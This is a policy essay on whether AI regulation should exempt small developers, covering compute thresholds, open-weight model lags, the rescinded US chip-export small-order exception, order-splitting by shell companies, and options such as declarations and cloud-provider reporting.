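A treaty binds states, but most AI rules apply to the companies, universities and individuals who train models. There are good reasons to spare the small ones, and governments have so far done so by setting high compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP or the 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked.

### Why leave small developers alone?

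Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. Somebody has to read the law, test the model, write up the results and answer the regulator's questions, whether the model cost two million euros to develop or a billion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for making an AI system or model comply with the EU AI Act, which is a fifth of the smaller budget and 0.04% of the larger. It also cites an expected overhead of up to 17% on development costs. Both figures are high-end forecasts, and there seem to be no good measurements yet of what small firms have paid. The paper examines how firms keep to the letter of the Act while avoiding its substance, and it lists the cost of compliance among their motives. Heavy requirements for small firms would therefore probably produce more avoidance as well as more paperwork.

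*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, warns that startups unable to manage even a light audit might forgo launching products. The largest companies would then face fewer competitors. University groups would find an audit even harder to afford, because they usually have no product sales to pay for it.

Regulators also have limited time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives this as one of two reasons for thresholds, the other being relief from burdensome compliance. Suppose a regulator has twenty evaluators, and studying one model properly takes two of them three months. The regulator can then study forty models a year. If 2,000 small developers each submitted one model, the evaluators would need fifty years to study them all and would have no time for the companies with the largest training runs.

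Those companies are few, and Belfield wants the compute threshold to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few systems. Developers that can afford that much computing can also afford lawyers, and Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of their costs.

Another argument for an exemption applies even if small developers catch up. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that better methods will bring today's most advanced abilities within reach of many more developers. If large companies develop such abilities first, under supervision, others have time to study the dangers and prepare defences before the abilities spread. This seems the best argument for an exemption, but it depends on how much time there is.

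### Starting from somebody else's model

A small developer can build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Several companies release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The gap on Epoch AI's index of ability is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it has widened slightly since October 2025.

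Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same field. One comparison in *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a lag of around ten months. However, its method credits an open model with every gap it closes on its release day, which can overstate that model's lag.

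Four to ten months is long enough to fix many software flaws that a new model has exposed, but probably too short to pass a law or build up a stock of vaccines. The argument from time is therefore sound for some dangers and weak for others.

Open models are free to download, but running a very large one costs money. The investor Tunguz describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as having 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fill the memory of eighteen H100s, which a startup can rent. For customers who pay by use, Tunguz calculates that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

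Further training on an existing model takes far less compute than the original training and can remove the guardrails the original developer built in. A firm could therefore have a model a few months behind the best, without the safeguards, and stay far below a threshold that counts only the compute the firm itself used.

Lawmakers have tried to write this into their definitions. The EU Act counts the compute used to enhance a model before release, including further training and the production of artificial training data. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a modified version of a large model as a new model only if the modification took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times the EU's threshold for a whole model, so hardly any small developer would have reached it. If a law instead counted the original developer's compute toward the total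 of anyone who adapts the model, a student who spent an afternoon adapting Kimi K3 could exceed the threshold.

Compute is even harder to count when a model learns from a stronger model's answers, as DistilBERT did. A developer that uses another company's model for this has no good way to know how much compute went into the answers.

This weakens the case for exempting developers by size, but also the case for regulating small ones. Once a dangerous model is on the internet, requiring a form from each startup that uses it will not undo the release. A check has to come before the release to be useful, and the duty would fall on the publisher, which is usually a large company with large training runs. The lighter question that remains is whether a small developer should have to tell anyone that it is adapting one of the most capable models.

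### The exemption for small chip orders

The United States wrote a size-based exemption for AI chips in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Eighteen close allies got easy terms, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of refusal. Most other countries could import chips up to a national cap of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027 combined.

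The exception let each buyer order up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. The bureau described this as well below what the most advanced models need. At full speed, 1,700 H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in 68 days and 10^26 in about 22 months. The rule controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

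To use the exception, the seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the year's limit, counting purchases from all sellers, and the seller had to send the certificate to the bureau within thirty days. The buyer also had to report when it reached the limit. These requirements gave the authorities a record of who had bought what, and in that respect the exception was closer to the revised Small Quantities Protocol than to the original.

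The rule's small-order exception had a gap, because its limit applied to each legal owner of the chips. The rule counted the chips of parents and subsidiaries together for the biggest approved data-centre companies, but its explanation of the small-order exception doesn't mention doing so. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* confirms that small orders also did not count towards the national cap. Ten buyers in one country, each using the full limit in all three years, could have imported about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the cap.

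Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, warned in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that smugglers would avoid scrutiny by making several chip purchases of about $40 million each, just under the exception's limit. The limit covered each buyer's purchases for the whole year, so a single buyer could not lawfully have done this. Several buyers could have, and Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes how quickly Chinese firms set up shell companies in third countries. Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping foreign rivals short of chips, but the weakness was real. The company acknowledged that the exception also served legitimate buyers, and it asked for a lower limit without proposing a number.

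Some officials in the Trump administration also wanted a lower exemption limit, according to *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025). A source in InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* mentioned a limit of 500 H100s. That limit would have helped only a little. To collect 17,000 chips in a year, a smuggler would have needed 34 buyers instead of ten, and registering 24 more companies costs very little next to $400 million worth of chips.

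The exception never got a proper test, because the Commerce Department withdrew the whole rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", but does not list order-splitting as a reason for the withdrawal.

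The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reports that the decision not to enforce the rule opened a way for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries to buy Nvidia chips without a licence. One person in the chip industry put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that sellers need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that, by the bureau's account, this requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed. If the estimate is even roughly right, a year of doubt about whether to check who owned the buyer let through far more chips than one small-order exception would have allowed most countries.

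A later draft, which officials were considering in March 2026, would have streamlined the review of orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026). To win an exemption, the chipmaker would have had to monitor the chips after export, and the buyer would have had to run software that stops them from being linked into large clusters. If such software worked, it would matter less who owned the chips, because nobody could combine them into large clusters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason.

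### Why companies are harder to keep track of than states

The IAEA deals with fewer than two hundred states, and it still took twenty years to move most of the small ones to an improved version of the protocol. There are thousands of AI developers, depending on what counts as one, and new ones appear every week. Unlike a state, a developer can dissolve before its reply to a regulator is due, and one holding company can own ten developers.

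Developers also rent chips, so the number a firm owns is a poor measure of what it can train. Inspectors who visit a startup's office may find thirty people and some laptops, because the chips it uses are in a data centre in another country that serves many other customers.

Companies are easier to regulate than states in one way. A state must consent to any change in its safeguards agreement, but a parliament can change the rules for every company in the country at once, and inspectors can get a court order to enter a building. A country can therefore fix a bad exemption for its developers faster than a bad exemption for states can be fixed, although a firm can move abroad.

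### Three ways to treat a small developer

A government could exempt small developers completely. Or it could ask them for a short declaration of who owns the firm, how much computing it uses and whether it builds on one of the most capable open models. The government would keep the right to check these declarations. A third option is to ask nothing of the developers and make cloud providers report large customers.

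| Design | What it would miss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Any danger below the line, including adapted open models and split work | Nobody, until something goes wrong |
| Short declaration with a right to check | Firms that never file, and false statements that no inspector happens to check | Every small developer, a little; the inspectorate, more |
| Reporting by cloud providers | Firms with their own chips, customers of foreign providers, and work too small to be reported | A limited number of providers, and their customers' privacy |

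If 2,000 small developers each had to bring one model into full compliance, the total would be roughly €800 million at the EU's published upper estimate of €400,000 per model. If each developer instead filed a declaration that took €5,000 of staff time, the total would be €10 million. Reports from fifty cloud providers, at €100,000 each, would cost €5 million. The €5,000 and €100,000 figures are guesses, but they would have to be at least eighty times too low for either lighter design to cost as much as full compliance.

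A full exemption would repeat the flaw of the original Small Quantities Protocol by relying on an unchecked claim to be small. Requiring a declaration is better only if someone checks some of the forms. Random checks would be slow. If ten of the 2,000 firms secretly worked as one, and a visit to any of them would reveal it, inspectors using the IAEA's sampling rule would have to visit 412 firms for a 90% chance of finding the group. Comparing the forms with company registers and cloud bills would be much cheaper and might find all ten at once.

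Cloud reporting seems the best place to start. Providers already know who pays them and for how many chips, so they would mostly be reporting what is in their accounts. The American rule of November 2026 on remote computing already places a duty on this side of the market. Developers that providers cannot see, mainly those with their own chips, would then file the declaration. It could also cover firms that adapt the most capable open models, since a cloud bill does not show what a customer is running.

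### Ten firms under one line

Suppose a law requires testing and reporting from any developer using more than 1,700 H100s, owned or rented, and exempts smaller developers. A holding company owns ten subsidiaries, and each rents 1,600 chips.

At full speed, one subsidiary would take 72 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^26. The ten together have 16,000 chips, which would reach 10^25 in about a week and 10^26 in 72 days if they worked as one cluster. Chips spread over distant sites would take longer, since they have to exchange data constantly during training.

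| Design | Law counts each firm alone | Law adds up firms with the same owner |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | No firm has any duty | The group is over the line, but no authority has the information to notice |
| Short declaration | Ten truthful forms, each showing 1,600 chips | The forms name the same owner, so the regulator sees 16,000 |
| Reporting by cloud providers | No customer is over 1,700, so no report | One provider would see 16,000; ten separate providers would each see 1,600 |

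Without the adding rule, the ten firms break no law under any of the designs, however good the inspectors are. With the rule, the outcome depends on what information is available, and the full exemption still fails because nobody has to report who owns the firms.

The last cell of the table shows a problem with cloud reports. If the ten subsidiaries rent from ten different providers, and providers report only customers above 1,700 chips, no provider sends a report. The reporting threshold therefore has to be well below the legal threshold. If providers reported every customer with 170 chips or more, along with its ultimate owner, the regulator would receive all ten reports and could add them up. A group that wanted 16,000 chips without appearing in any report would need at least 95 firms, each with a contract, a bank account and someone to run it. More people would then know about the arrangement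 and could reveal it.

MIRI found the same weakness in its draft treaty's 16-chip limit. The draft already banned linking unregistered sites to train a model, but MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the operators of any single small site could deny taking part. MIRI added a second limit, on the chips' total memory, which it estimates nearly doubles the cost of cheating this way. MIRI also relies on inspections and on whistleblowers, since somebody has to install and maintain each site.

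Adding firms together can also burden small, independent firms. An investment fund might own 10% of each of fifty unconnected startups, each with 400 chips. If the law grouped firms by shared investors, all fifty would count as one developer with 20,000 chips and face duties meant for the largest companies. The law should therefore combine only firms under common control, such as those with the same majority owner. Each combined group should have to comply only once, so the holding company's €400,000 compliance cost for one model would come to €40,000 for each of its ten subsidiaries.

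A control test would still miss ten independent firms that agree to train one model together. To cover them, the law would have to count all the compute used to train the model, regardless of who owned or rented the chips, and hold each participant responsible for the total. Cloud bills alone would not reveal such an agreement, so the regulator would need the training records. This is a reason to keep the right to inspect even firms that look small on every other measure.
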